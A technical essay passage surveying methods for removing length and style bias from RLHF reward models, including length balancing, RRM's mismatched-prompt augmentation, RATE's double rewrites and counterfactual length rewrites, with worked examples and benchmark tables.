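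The effect of balancing on the trained policies also differed by dataset. On Stack, PPO with the balanced reward model produced responses averaging 148 tokens, against 203 for the starting model and 257 for standard PPO. The judges preferred these shorter responses to standard PPO's 57% of the time, a fairly strong result for balancing, since these judges may like long answers. On RLCD, PPO with the balanced reward model produced responses averaging 82 tokens, against 94 for standard PPO, and the judges preferred them only 44% of the time. Singhal and colleagues report no policy result for balancing on WebGPT. They suggest that balancing worked on Stack because that dataset may have other easily learned features.

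### What balancing subtracts

The effect of balancing on the scores follows from the label model in the previous section, where the log-odds that $Y_1$ wins are $\beta_s S+\beta_a A$ (taking $\alpha$ as 0). Here $S$ is the lead in quality and $A$ the lead in length. Let $\ell(A)$ be the log-odds of winning among all pairs with length lead $A$, whatever their quality. In the bottom bucket of the example, the longer response wins 80% of the time, so $\ell=\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Dropping surplus pairs multiplies the odds of every pair in a bucket by the same factor. In the balanced data, the log-odds are therefore

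$$\beta_s S+\beta_a A-\ell(A).$$

An ideal correction would subtract $\beta_a A$, the labellers' preference for length itself. Balancing subtracts $\ell(A)$, which also includes any quality that tends to come with length. The two are equal only if length and quality are unrelated and, strictly, if quality doesn't vary within a bucket.

Balancing therefore doesn't distinguish padded answers from fuller ones. Suppose that in the bottom bucket three quarters of the longer responses are fuller and win 90% of the time, while the rest are padded and win 50% of the time, so that longer responses win 80% overall. Balancing keeps a quarter of the pairs that the longer response won and all those it lost. In the remaining pairs, the fuller responses win 69% of the time and the padded ones 20%. A reward model that can recognise padding will still prefer the fuller answers, but less strongly than the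 labellers did, and will score padded answers below shorter ones that the labellers thought equally good. A reward model that can't recognise padding will not reward length in either kind. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that spurious features are partly informative about quality, and that balancing removes this information along with the bias.

In the extreme case, labellers care only about quality, and longer answers happen to be better. Then $\beta_a$ is zero, but balancing still subtracts $\ell(A)$, so the training data favours the shorter of two equally good responses. The slightly negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack might be a mild case of this.

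### Bias that an overall balance hides

Balancing can also correct too little. Suppose another 1,000 pairs all have similar length differences. In 500 of them, one response is clearly better, and it is usually the shorter one, so the longer response wins 150. In the other 500, the responses are about equally good, and the longer one wins 350. The longer response wins half of all the pairs, so balancing drops none. But a reward model that has learned to judge the clear cases by their content can add a length bonus with little increase in its loss on them, and the bonus lowers its loss on the close pairs. The bonus that minimizes loss on the close pairs alone is $\ln(350/150)$, or about 0.85.

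A dataset can also be balanced overall but unbalanced within topics. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of pairs about programming and 30% of an equal number of pairs about summaries. Because a reward model takes the prompt as input, it can still learn to favor longer responses about programming and shorter ones about summaries. Some of that difference may be right, since the best length depends on the task. Developers who think it isn't can balance within each topic, but this makes the buckets smaller and drops more pairs. They can't balance within levels of quality, because no dataset records quality independently of the labels.

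A reward model free of length bias needs length and label to be independent among pairs with the same gap in quality, but balancing makes them independent only across the dataset as a whole. Schrouff and colleagues prove more generally that balancing a dataset is not equivalent to deleting an arrow from its causal graph, and they illustrate this with images of handwritten digits. When coloured noise at the top of the image was the only spurious cue, balancing it against the label raised accuracy on neutral data from 71.7% to 88.0%. When they added a green cross that was also associated with the label, and balanced only the colour, accuracy was 76.9% on data like the training set but 64.7% on neutral data. In a third test, where the colour depended on both the label and the nuisance variable, balancing left the classifier wrong on practically every image in its worst group. Length in preference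 data seems closer to this third case than to the first, because a response's token count reflects both its content and its padding.

Equal average lengths are even weaker evidence that a dataset is free of length bias. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a standard reward model on about 80,000 public preference pairs from Skywork. The chosen side was shorter on average (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt), yet the model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with length on RM-Bench. They conclude that the Bradley-Terry objective itself is prone to pick up such patterns. They may be right, but the averages don't establish that the pairs were free of length bias. For example, if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer in nine pairs and 1,290 tokens shorter in a tenth, it is 84 tokens shorter on average,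 even though the longer response is chosen in nine of the ten pairs.

In *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic dataset, a reward model chose among five candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen responses were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest candidate won for 30.8% of prompts. *PIKA* takes this as a sign that length was not the dominant factor. That is a fair reading, but if the choices had been unrelated to length, the longest candidate would have won only about 20% of the time.

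### Balancing as one step among several

More recent work tends to use balancing together with other corrections, which makes its own contribution hard to see. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, trained small reward models on separate aspects of quality and used them to pick the most consistent pairs for DPO. To keep length out of the selection, they used length-balanced sampling, which only partly evens out the data. If the chosen response is at least as long in a share $f^+$ of the pairs and shorter in a share $f^-$, they draw the first kind with the share

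$$\hat f^+=\frac{e^{f^+/\tau}}{e^{f^+/\tau}+e^{f^-/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how far to go. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 1 gives 0.55, and higher temperatures come closer to 0.5. Below about 0.49 the formula makes the imbalance worse. It also ignores the size of the difference, so large leads can stay predictive. Zhang and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward model's loss as well. When they removed both, the selected data produced a worse policy, but they didn't remove the balancing alone.

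After the ChatGLM project balanced its data by length, its larger model's responses still grew from 306 tokens to 380 with PPO and 411 with DPO. The smaller model's responses shortened slightly with PPO, from 255 tokens to 237, but grew to 428 with DPO. Hou and colleagues say that the biases "could not be entirely eliminated". There was no run on unbalanced data, so we can't tell how much longer the responses would have become without balancing.

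Developers who generate their own preference pairs can build the balance into the labels instead of dropping anything. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, started with a policy already trained by DPO, whose probabilities imply a score for any response. They drew 16 responses to each prompt from the policy and scored them with

$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|,$$

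where $|y|$ is the length in characters. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, and the policy then went through another round of DPO on these pairs. This is length-regularised labelling. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ by random search, looking for the value that brought the average length gap between chosen and rejected responses closest to zero. Without the penalty, the chosen responses were 1,031 characters longer on average. With $\alpha=0.023$, they were 21 characters shorter.

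They then compared policies trained on the differently labelled pairs, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model with a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval.

| Length penalty $\alpha$ | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

The penalty that closed the average gap gave the best policy on both measures. Doubling it cut the responses to well under half that length and lost most of the improvement, even on the measure that corrects for length, so the responses had evidently lost content as well as padding. The results support choosing the penalty by the length gap, at least among these three settings. But the search uses only the average gap, so it can leave the same hidden imbalances as the Skywork averages. The penalty per character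 is also the same for a fuller answer as for a padded one.

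## Pairing prompts with responses to other prompts

Length balancing corrects one feature, which someone has to choose in advance. In 2024, Liu and colleagues published RRM (robust reward model), a method meant to correct for every feature a reader could judge without seeing the prompt, including features nobody has thought of. It adds training pairs in which at least one response was written for a different prompt. In these pairs, a long, neatly formatted response loses to a short one if only the short one answers the actual prompt, so length and formatting don't help a reward model predict the winner.

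### The fourteen new pairs

The algorithm starts from an ordinary preference dataset, in which the $i$-th pair has a prompt $x^i$, a chosen response $y_c^i$ and a rejected response $y_r^i$. It shuffles the dataset twice to give each pair $i$ two random partners, $j$ and $k$. The prompt $x^i$ then has its own two responses, which are on-topic, and four that answer the prompts of $j$ and $k$. These six responses can form 15 pairs. The original pair keeps its label, and the other 14 are labeled by rule.

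| Pairs shown with prompt $x^i$ | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| $y_c^i$ against each of $y_c^j$, $y_r^j$, $y_c^k$, $y_r^k$ | 4 | $y_c^i$ preferred |
| $y_r^i$ against each of $y_c^j$, $y_r^j$, $y_c^k$, $y_r^k$ | 4 | $y_r^i$ preferred |
| $y_c^j$ against $y_r^j$, and $y_c^k$ against $y_r^k$ | 2 | Tie |
| Each of $y_c^j$, $y_r^j$ against each of $y_c^k$, $y_r^k$ | 4 | Tie |

Suppose prompt $i$ asks how to boil an egg, prompt $j$ asks about tax returns and prompt $k$ asks for a poem. Under the egg prompt, even the rejected egg answer beats the tax answers and poems, which all tie with one another. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected response is still acceptable, because a language model has usually written it for that prompt. Using all three prompts would give 45 combinations, but the algorithm keeps only those with $x^i$. Each pair in the dataset serves as $i$ in turn, so every prompt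 is used.

The labels reflect the two independences in the causal graph. One of the two tax answers wins under the tax prompt, but they tie under the egg prompt, so the label changes even though the style, including the difference in length, is the same. Under the egg prompt, the egg answer beats responses to other prompts whether they are long or short, so changing the style doesn't affect the label.

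### Why features nobody named balance out

In the eight new pairs with a winner, every response in the dataset wins four times and loses four times. All four wins are under its own prompt. The losses occur because each of the two shuffles moves it to one other prompt, where it loses to both on-topic responses. The chosen and rejected sides of these pairs therefore contain the same responses equally often, and so the same lengths, tones and emojis.

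It follows that length can't predict the winner in these pairs. Any two responses to different prompts are as likely to meet under one's prompt as under the other's, so the longer one wins half the time on average. If it wins 60% of the original pairs, which is about the share in Liu and colleagues' data, then among all nine pairs with a winner it wins

$$\frac{0.6+8\times 0.5}{9}\approx 0.51.$$

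For a reward model that uses only length, the length bonus that best fits the labels falls from $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, to 0.04. Adding the six ties lowers it to 0.03. This reduction doesn't require measuring length, and the same calculation works for bold type or a cheerful tone.

Singhal and colleagues' mismatched pairs were not neutral in this way, because the losing response was always one chosen for another prompt. Chosen responses tend to be longer, so these pairs tend to penalize length. This may explain why a small number of them greatly reduced the correlation between score and length.

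### Keeping only the hard pairs

Fourteen new pairs for each of the 700,000 originals gives 9.8 million new pairs, many of them too easy for a reward model to learn anything from. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model on the original pairs, ran it on a random half of the new ones, and kept only those where the predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. The label is 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, so a pair with a winner stays if the model gives the on-topic response a probability of 0.8 or less, and a tie stays if the model gives either response 0.7 or more. About 1.7 million of the 4.9 million pairs remained, which brought the training set to 2.4 million.

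This filter upsets the exact balance in two opposing ways. First, it raises the share of biased original pairs from a fifteenth of the data to 29%. If the surviving added pairs were neutral on length and included ties in the old proportion, the longer response would win about 54% of the pairs with a winner instead of 51%. Second, the surviving added pairs are probably not neutral. A model that rewards long answers will be confident about an on-topic response that is also the longer one, so the filter tends to drop such pairs and keep those with a longer foreign response. In the final training data, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones. The filter should also shift the data against anything else that the first model had learned to reward, so it probably does more than save computing time.

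### Results on RewardBench

Liu and colleagues trained both reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model. Both are pairwise ranking models, which read the prompt with both responses and output the probability that the first response is better. Ties are easy to include because their target is 0.5. A Bradley-Terry model scores each response separately and needs an extra rule for ties. When Lu and colleagues reran RRM with such a model, on 70,000 pairs from the same collection, they penalised the squared difference between the two scores in a tied pair. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, reran RRM with both designs on UltraFeedback. The results below are RewardBench accuracies without and with the new pairs, all using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

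| Run | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, pairwise | 80.6 → 84.2 | 97.8 → 96.5 | 51.5 → 65.6 | 78.5 → 83.9 | 94.6 → 90.6 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, pairwise | 81.2 → 82.5 | 97.9 → 97.1 | 63.6 → 71.1 | 77.5 → 74.7 | 85.9 → 87.3 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | 79.1 → 83.5 | 97.3 → 97.2 | 58.9 → 69.2 | 69.3 → 73.1 | 91.2 → 94.4 |
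| Lu and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | 83.1 → 84.4 | 96.4 → 97.2 | 63.4 → 68.0 | 89.7 → 81.0 | 82.9 → 91.4 |

The average and Chat Hard scores rose in every run, with the average going from 80.61% to 84.15% in the original one. Chat Hard also rose in every comparison the three groups made with other base models. This is good evidence that the method has an effect, but perhaps not that it removes style bias, because many Chat Hard items pair a correct response with a polished answer to a slightly different instruction. The new pairs train a reward model to reject similar answers.

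Reasoning fell by four points in the original run but rose in the three reruns, so the method doesn't seem to cause the loss. Safety rose in two runs and fell in two. Lu and colleagues' safety score fell by almost nine points (and by 14 with a 2-billion-parameter model), which might be related to the four pairs that use a rejected response as the preferred one. If labellers rejected a response because it was harmful, those pairs train the model to prefer it to harmless answers to other questions. The safety filter that Liu and colleagues suggest would prevent harmful responses from being used as the preferred ones.

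### Results for policies

A reward model's benchmark accuracy matters less than how it performs when used to select responses or train a policy. Liu and colleagues tested best-of-N selection from Gemma-2-9b-it's responses to the AlpacaEval prompts, and also trained policies with DPO. For each UltraFeedback prompt, Gemma generated five responses, the reward model compared all ten pairs, and the best and worst responses became a training pair. For comparison, they trained ODIN, a reward model that has separate outputs for quality and length and is trained to keep the quality score uncorrelated with length.

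| Policy | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
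| DPO | RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

With DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 33.46% to 52.49%, ahead of ODIN's 48.29%, and the responses became 29% shorter. The raw win rates are in one respect more persuasive, because they aren't corrected for length and the judge tends to favour long answers. The best-of-64 responses selected by RRM were 41% shorter than those selected by the ordinary reward model and still won more often, 63.0% against 57.6%. Selecting from 64 candidates instead of 8 raised the length-controlled win rate by 15 points with RRM and by 4 with the ordinary reward model. A 2-billion-parameter version of RRM did nearly as well, with a length-controlled win rate of 60.4% for best of 64, although its RewardBench average had risen by only 1.2 points.

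The ties contributed little or nothing. Leaving them out lowered the length-controlled win rate by 0.8 points but raised the overall MT-Bench score from 8.31 to 8.44. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions that a language model grades out of 10. The second-turn score rose from 7.87 to 8.21, while the first-turn score fell from 8.70 to 8.65. Liu and colleagues describe this as a slight loss of quality without ties, but the results are mixed, and differences this small could easily be noise. A developer with a Bradley-Terry model could probably use only the eight pairs with a winner.

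### The planted phrase

Liu and colleagues tested a spurious feature that they had planted themselves. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a random 10% of the chosen responses and trained both reward models again. They then had Gemma-2-9b-it generate 8 or 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, added the phrase to a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them, and counted how often best-of-N returned a response with the phrase.

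A reward model indifferent to the phrase would select responses containing it as often as the researchers had added it. A model that always preferred the phrase would select such a response whenever one was among the candidates. If the phrase was added to 5% of responses, that would happen 34% of the time with 8 candidates and 96% with 64, so a large N makes it easier to detect a preference for even a rare phrase. RRM selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. It also did better in a second test, in which the researchers put some chosen responses in bold type, added an emoji to some, then counted emojis in the responses the model selected.

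Counting the pairs shows why this should work. In the original pairs, the phrase appears only in winners, so a response with the phrase always wins. In the eight new pairs, a response with the phrase wins as often as it loses. Across all nine pairs, before the filter, an average of 0.86 pairs per prompt have the phrase in only one response, and that response wins in an average of 0.48 pairs per prompt. The phrase therefore predicts the winner 56% of the time, down from 100%. Favoring the phrase still helps a reward model predict the winner, but much less.

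The planted cues were easy cases for the method because the researchers added them at random, regardless of the prompt. Real stylistic habits often vary with the kind of question.

### Is the causal arrow gone?

Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that if a reward model trains on the original and new pairs together, the causal graph has no arrow from the artifact $A$ to the label $C$, which is a stronger claim than a reduction. They prove this by contradiction. An arrow would violate the two independences, which the new pairs satisfy by construction.

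The proof doesn't establish this, because it considers only the new pairs. The training data still includes the original pairs, whose labels reflect any preference labellers had for longer answers among equally good ones. Adding the new pairs weakens the arrow but doesn't remove it. The proposition is also about the labels, whereas the function the network learns from them is what matters in use.

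A more serious difficulty is that a reward model could fit all the new pairs and keep its whole length bias. Let $t(x,y)$ be 1 if the response is on-topic and 0 if it is foreign, let $\ell(y)$ be its length in hundreds of tokens, and take the score

$$r(x,y)=t(x,y)\,\big(5+0.2\,\ell(y)\big).$$

Any two responses to other prompts both score 0, so they tie. An on-topic response of 100 tokens scores 5.2, so it beats any response to another prompt with a probability of 0.99. But an on-topic response of 300 tokens still scores 0.4 higher than one of 100 tokens, just as it would have without the new pairs. This model removes the effect of style only for off-topic responses. In best-of-N selection, all the candidates answer the prompt, so the model would still favor longer ones just as strongly.

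The additive score $5\,t(x,y)+0.2\,\ell(y)$, by contrast, gives a foreign response (one written for another prompt) of 300 tokens a lead of 0.4 over a foreign response of 100 tokens. The tie label penalises that lead, so training pushes the length bonus towards zero for all responses. Both solutions are compatible with the data. If anything, the score that applies the length bonus only to on-topic responses fits better, because it also matches the bias in the original pairs. Which solution a network ends up near depends on what is easy for it to learn.

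Reward models can easily detect the topic. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored each response under its own prompt and four random others. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave the highest score under the right prompt for 88% to 99% of responses, compared with 20% by chance. When every response was replaced with the same stock reply, the right prompt came first about as often as chance, so the models were matching responses to prompts and not just scoring some prompts higher. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model with responses to other prompts. The attack never succeeded on any of 128 prompts.

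If ordinary reward models can already reject responses to other prompts this well, they learn little from many of the eight pairs with a winner, and the signal needed for the switch is available from the start. This ability may vary by subject, since *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question from a reasoning problem changed the reward relatively little. The ability is also weaker when the mismatch is subtle. Lu and colleagues had a language model write two longer versions of each good answer, one faithful and one that drifted slightly off the question. An ordinary reward model preferred the faithful version exactly half the time. Responses to similar prompts would therefore be harder and probably more useful partners than random ones. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier method, Contrast Instructions, that used responses to similar prompts,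 but RRM draws its partners at random and relies on the filter to find the difficult ones.

The drop in length is the best evidence against this objection. All 64 candidates in the best-of-64 test were responses to the same prompt they were judged on, so a reward model that had learned only the switch would have selected responses about as long as before. Instead, the average length fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770. Training on responses to other prompts evidently changed how the model judged on-topic ones, and the planted phrase result supports this too. Srivastava and colleagues also found that accuracy on reWordBench's altered items rose from 60.0% to 64.7%. So the network seems to learn something closer to the additive solution than the training required. It is unclear how close, because the average length alone doesn't show what an unbiased reward model would have selected.

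None of this evidence covers style preferences that depend on the prompt. For example, a reward model can still prefer long programming answers and short summaries after this augmentation, as it can after length balancing. For a programming prompt, the new pairs compare both on-topic answers with the same four responses to other prompts, so they contain no information about whether the longer programming answer should win. The new pairs may even strengthen some prompt-dependent preferences. Code blocks are common in programming answers and rare elsewhere, so under a programming prompt a code block is a good sign that a response is on-topic, and training on the eight pairs with a winner teaches the model to reward it. The graph includes such features in the contextual signal $S$, which is correct when the user needs a code block but not when it is only customary.

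### What has overtaken it

RRM dates from September 2024, and its base models are now old and small. It still has the advantage of needing no new labels or generated text, only a first reward model for the filter and a final training run on about 3.4 times as many pairs. But because it generates no text, it can only recombine responses it already has. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes RRM as working "within the bounds of the existing preference dataset" and instead generates new responses on which the reward model fails.

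Bukharin and colleagues also look for failures, by training a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. They then add about 1,000 of these to the training data as rejected responses. In reinforcement learning with 8-billion-parameter Llama models, they found RRM "quite a strong baseline", but training stayed stable for longer with their adversarial responses. They regard their method and RRM as complementary. Their whole procedure uses about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

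Srivastava and colleagues call RRM-style augmentation coarse, and add rewrites that change one aspect of quality at a time. They also keep a version of RRM's ties, which they make by attaching an irrelevant question to a pair of answers. With the pairwise 9-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 87.8% on RewardBench and RRM averaged 82.5%. Most of the difference was in Safety and Reasoning. On Chat Hard, RRM scored higher in three of their six comparisons.

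A more recent alternative, *HARVE* (2026), edits the trained reward model and leaves the training data unchanged. It uses a small set of contrasting examples to find directions in the model's internal state associated with exploitable features, then removes those directions from the weights that compute the score. Across eight reward models, this worked better than fine-tuning when tested on 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit. Unlike RRM, it requires examples of the exploits in advance.

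## Rewriting a response to change only its length or only its content

A reward model trained on responses to other prompts can keep its length bias when it compares answers to the same prompt. Counterfactual pairs target those comparisons directly. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and they differ in one property while the rest is held as fixed as possible. Researchers make these pairs by having a language model rewrite an existing response, for instance to shorten it without changing what it says, so the quality of the pairs depends on the quality of the rewriting.

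### What else a rewrite changes

Rewriting tends to shift the content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared people's revisions of their essays with revisions by GPT-5-mini, using embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together. People's revisions moved the essays short distances in varied directions. GPT-5-mini moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when asked to make minimal edits, and its versions ended up in a region with no human-written essays. If rewrites are this similar, a reward model could learn to recognise the rewriter and use that as a cue.

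Rewriting can also change other style features. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos when asked to change only the sentiment or the opening word. When a response was itself a question, the model often answered it instead of rewriting it. After two changes of sentiment, a neutral question about folding clothes to the same size contained the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

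The rewrite can also fail to make the intended change. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* reports that fine-tuned language models struggle to follow explicit length instructions. Removing a property seems harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), GPT-5-mini rewrote responses and then graded the rewrites from 1 to 10 on how well they changed only the target property. Additions averaged 9.38 and removals 7.97. When the researchers dropped unsuitable cases and pointed the model to the passages to edit, the averages rose to 9.60 for additions and 9.32 for removals. A second model gave similar grades, but both graders were models rather than people.

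Automatic checks may miss changes in meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made one small change to each of 80 passages, such as to how certain or how frequent something was. Four language models then judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. They wrongly approved the change 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points more often when the prose around it had also been rewritten. A short checklist of the commitments that had to stay the same lowered the error by 24.0 to 76.0 points.

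### Rewriting twice

The Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), developed by Reber and colleagues, estimates how much a reward model responds to one attribute, such as length or sentiment. RATE rewrites each response to switch the attribute, then rewrites the result to switch it back. It compares the scores of these two rewrites and ignores the original's score.

Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of response $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. For a response that has the attribute, the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates of its effect on the score are

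$$r(x,y)-r(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) \quad\text{and}\quad r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-r(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)).$$

To test this, the researchers picked an attribute that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They put typos into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. One review scored as follows.

| Version of the review | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
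|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is $-7.6-(-5.6)=-2.0$, which wrongly suggests that opening with a vowel lowers the reward. The double-rewrite estimate is $-5.6-(-5.6)=0$, which is correct because both rewritten responses lack the original typos. Across the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero.

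Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes follow the same distribution in both directions. The second is that these changes add an amount to the score that doesn't depend on the attribute or anything else in the response. The changes then add the same expected amount to both scores, which cancels in the subtraction.

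The first assumption is doubtful for length. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 to the score for extra length and 0.4 for one more relevant fact. A language model shortens a long answer by dropping a fact, then lengthens it by adding a new one. RATE would estimate the effect of length as 0.7, because only the longer rewrite contains the new fact. If the language model had lengthened the answer with filler, RATE would have given the correct 0.3.

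Even so, the correction matters a great deal for length. Reber and colleagues report scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of informal explanations. One carelessly typed answer about shooting games scored 0.117 originally, 0.155 after lengthening and 0.147 after shortening again. The estimated effect of length is therefore 0.038 with one rewrite but 0.007 with two, so most of the apparent gain came from tidying the answer. Across all eight answers, the average effect is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few to establish the size of the effect, but in the full results for several leading reward models, the effect of length was also much smaller than in a plain comparison of long and short responses.

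Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of plain comparisons between score and length. That is a reasonable objection to correlations like the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT, but it doesn't explain why PPO then made the responses more than twice as long.

RATE evaluates reward models but doesn't fix them. Its errors cancel out over many responses, but each training pair has to be correct on its own. Developers could still use the idea by building training pairs from two rewrites, so that both responses contain the rewriter's artifacts.

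### From 50,000 pairs to 945,000 rewrites

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used rewrites to retrain a reward model. They began with 699,000 public preference pairs and sorted the responses into five length bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens, treating responses in the same bin as equally long. They kept pairs in which the preferred response was in a longer bin than the other, left out pairs from the two extreme bins, and drew 50,000 of the remaining 225,358.

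GPT-4o-mini then wrote about 945,000 rewrites, or 19 per pair, of two kinds.

- Content-fixed rewrites (474,000) keep the meaning and move the response into the other response's length bin. The model adds or removes filler, redundant phrases and repeated points, paraphrases, or changes the format.
- Length-fixed rewrites (471,000) stay in the same bin and change the meaning. The model removes details, adds examples, replaces facts, or turns figurative language into literal statements.

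The instructions in Kim and colleagues' appendix explain some of the likely errors. To shorten a response, the model must make it 40% shorter and also reach the target bin. These demands conflict when a 1,000-token response has to end up below 204 tokens. Changing the format can mean turning prose into bullet points, which deliberately alters a second spurious feature. The length-fixed instructions require only a different meaning, which need not be worse. In the paper's example, an answer about a musician's albums, one rewrite changes his fourth album to his fifth, while another adds the names of hit singles, which arguably improves the answer.

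Kim and colleagues used a similarity filter to catch rewrites that had changed the wrong thing. They trained a classifier to output 1 for content-fixed rewrites and 0 for length-fixed ones, then applied it to the same rewrites and dropped those it misclassified, which were less than 1% of the total. Because the training labels recorded only which instruction had produced each rewrite, the classifier learned to tell the two kinds of instruction apart. If content-fixed rewrites regularly lose a detail, the classifier learns to treat that loss as normal for the class. The high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that these rewrites kept their meaning.

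### The preference-flip test

Kim and colleagues define length bias as preferring a longer response with worse content. They test for it by checking whether a preference survives a change of length. Call the longer, preferred response $A$ and the shorter one $B$. Let $A'$ be a content-fixed rewrite of $A$ at $B$'s length, and $B'$ a content-fixed rewrite of $B$ at $A$'s length. A preference flip occurs when a reward model that scored $A$ above $B$ scores $A'$ below $B$, or $A$ below $B'$. With $K$ rewrites of each response, the flip ratio is

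$$F=\frac{\#\{k: r(A'_k)<r(B)\}+\#\{k: r(A)<r(B'_k)\}}{2K},$$

and the pair counts as length-biased if $F$ is above one half.

The test flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47.43%. The researchers had selected pairs in which the winning response was longer, so this figure is not the rate of length bias in the whole dataset. Most flip ratios were close to 0 or 1, so few pairs were borderline under the majority rule.

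Rewriting both responses partly offsets the effect of the rewriter's polish. If the reward model scores GPT-4o-mini's tidy prose higher, $A'$ gains against $B$, which prevents flips, but $B'$ also gains against $A$, which causes them. The effects of content changes don't offset each other in this way. If shortening $A$ removes facts and lengthening $B$ adds some, both kinds of comparison will flip even for a reward model that ignores length.

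For each flagged pair, Kim and colleagues kept the rewrites that had caused a flip and labelled them with the reversed preference. They also added length-fixed rewrites ($A''$ below), assuming that each is worse than its original.

| Kind of training pair | Chosen | Rejected | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip after shortening $A$ | $B$ | $A'$ | Reward model's reversal |
| Flip after lengthening $B$ | $B'$ | $A$ | Reward model's reversal |
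| Length-fixed | $A$ | $A''$ | Assumption that the rewrite is worse |

The dataset combined 198,778 flipped pairs with 213,699 length-fixed ones. Removing duplicates left 412,286 training triplets (prompt, chosen response, rejected response). GPT-4o-mini's response is always the rejected one in the length-fixed pairs, which make up more than half of the total. If the flips divide evenly between shortened and lengthened responses, its response is rejected in about 76% of all pairs. A reward model could therefore fit much of this data by giving lower scores to responses in GPT-4o-mini's style.

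### When the new label is wrong

Kim and colleagues removed the dataset's labels and had a reference reward model score everything, so the labels on the flipped pairs come from a model rather than from people. They call the reference model OpenLLaMA-3B, which is also the name of the base language model their own reward models start from. Following one invented pair through the pipeline shows how the test can diagnose length bias correctly and still produce a wrong label.

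A user asks why a bicycle chain slips. Response $A$ explains three possible causes in 260 tokens. Response $B$ gives one cause in 90 tokens, in a friendly tone. The labeller prefers $A$ because the two additional causes are useful. Suppose the reference model gives 0.1 for each cause, 0.4 for a friendly tone and 0.3 for every hundred tokens, and the rewrites preserve content and tone perfectly.

| Response | Causes | Friendly tone | Tokens | Score |
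|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 3 | No | 260 | 1.08 |
| $B$ | 1 | Yes | 90 | 0.77 |
| $A'$, shortened | 3 | No | 90 | 0.57 |
| $B'$, lengthened | 1 | Yes | 260 | 1.28 |

The reference model scores $A$ above $B$, which matches the labeller's choice. But it scores $A'$ below $B$ and $A$ below $B'$. Both comparisons reverse the original result, so the pipeline flags the pair. The flag is correct, because the reference model did score $A$ higher for its length. The new training pairs then label $B$ as better than $A'$ and $B'$ as better than $A$. Both labels are wrong, because the labeller would still prefer three causes to one. When the lengths are equal, the reference model's ranking depends on its bias towards a friendly tone, and the new reward model learns that bias.

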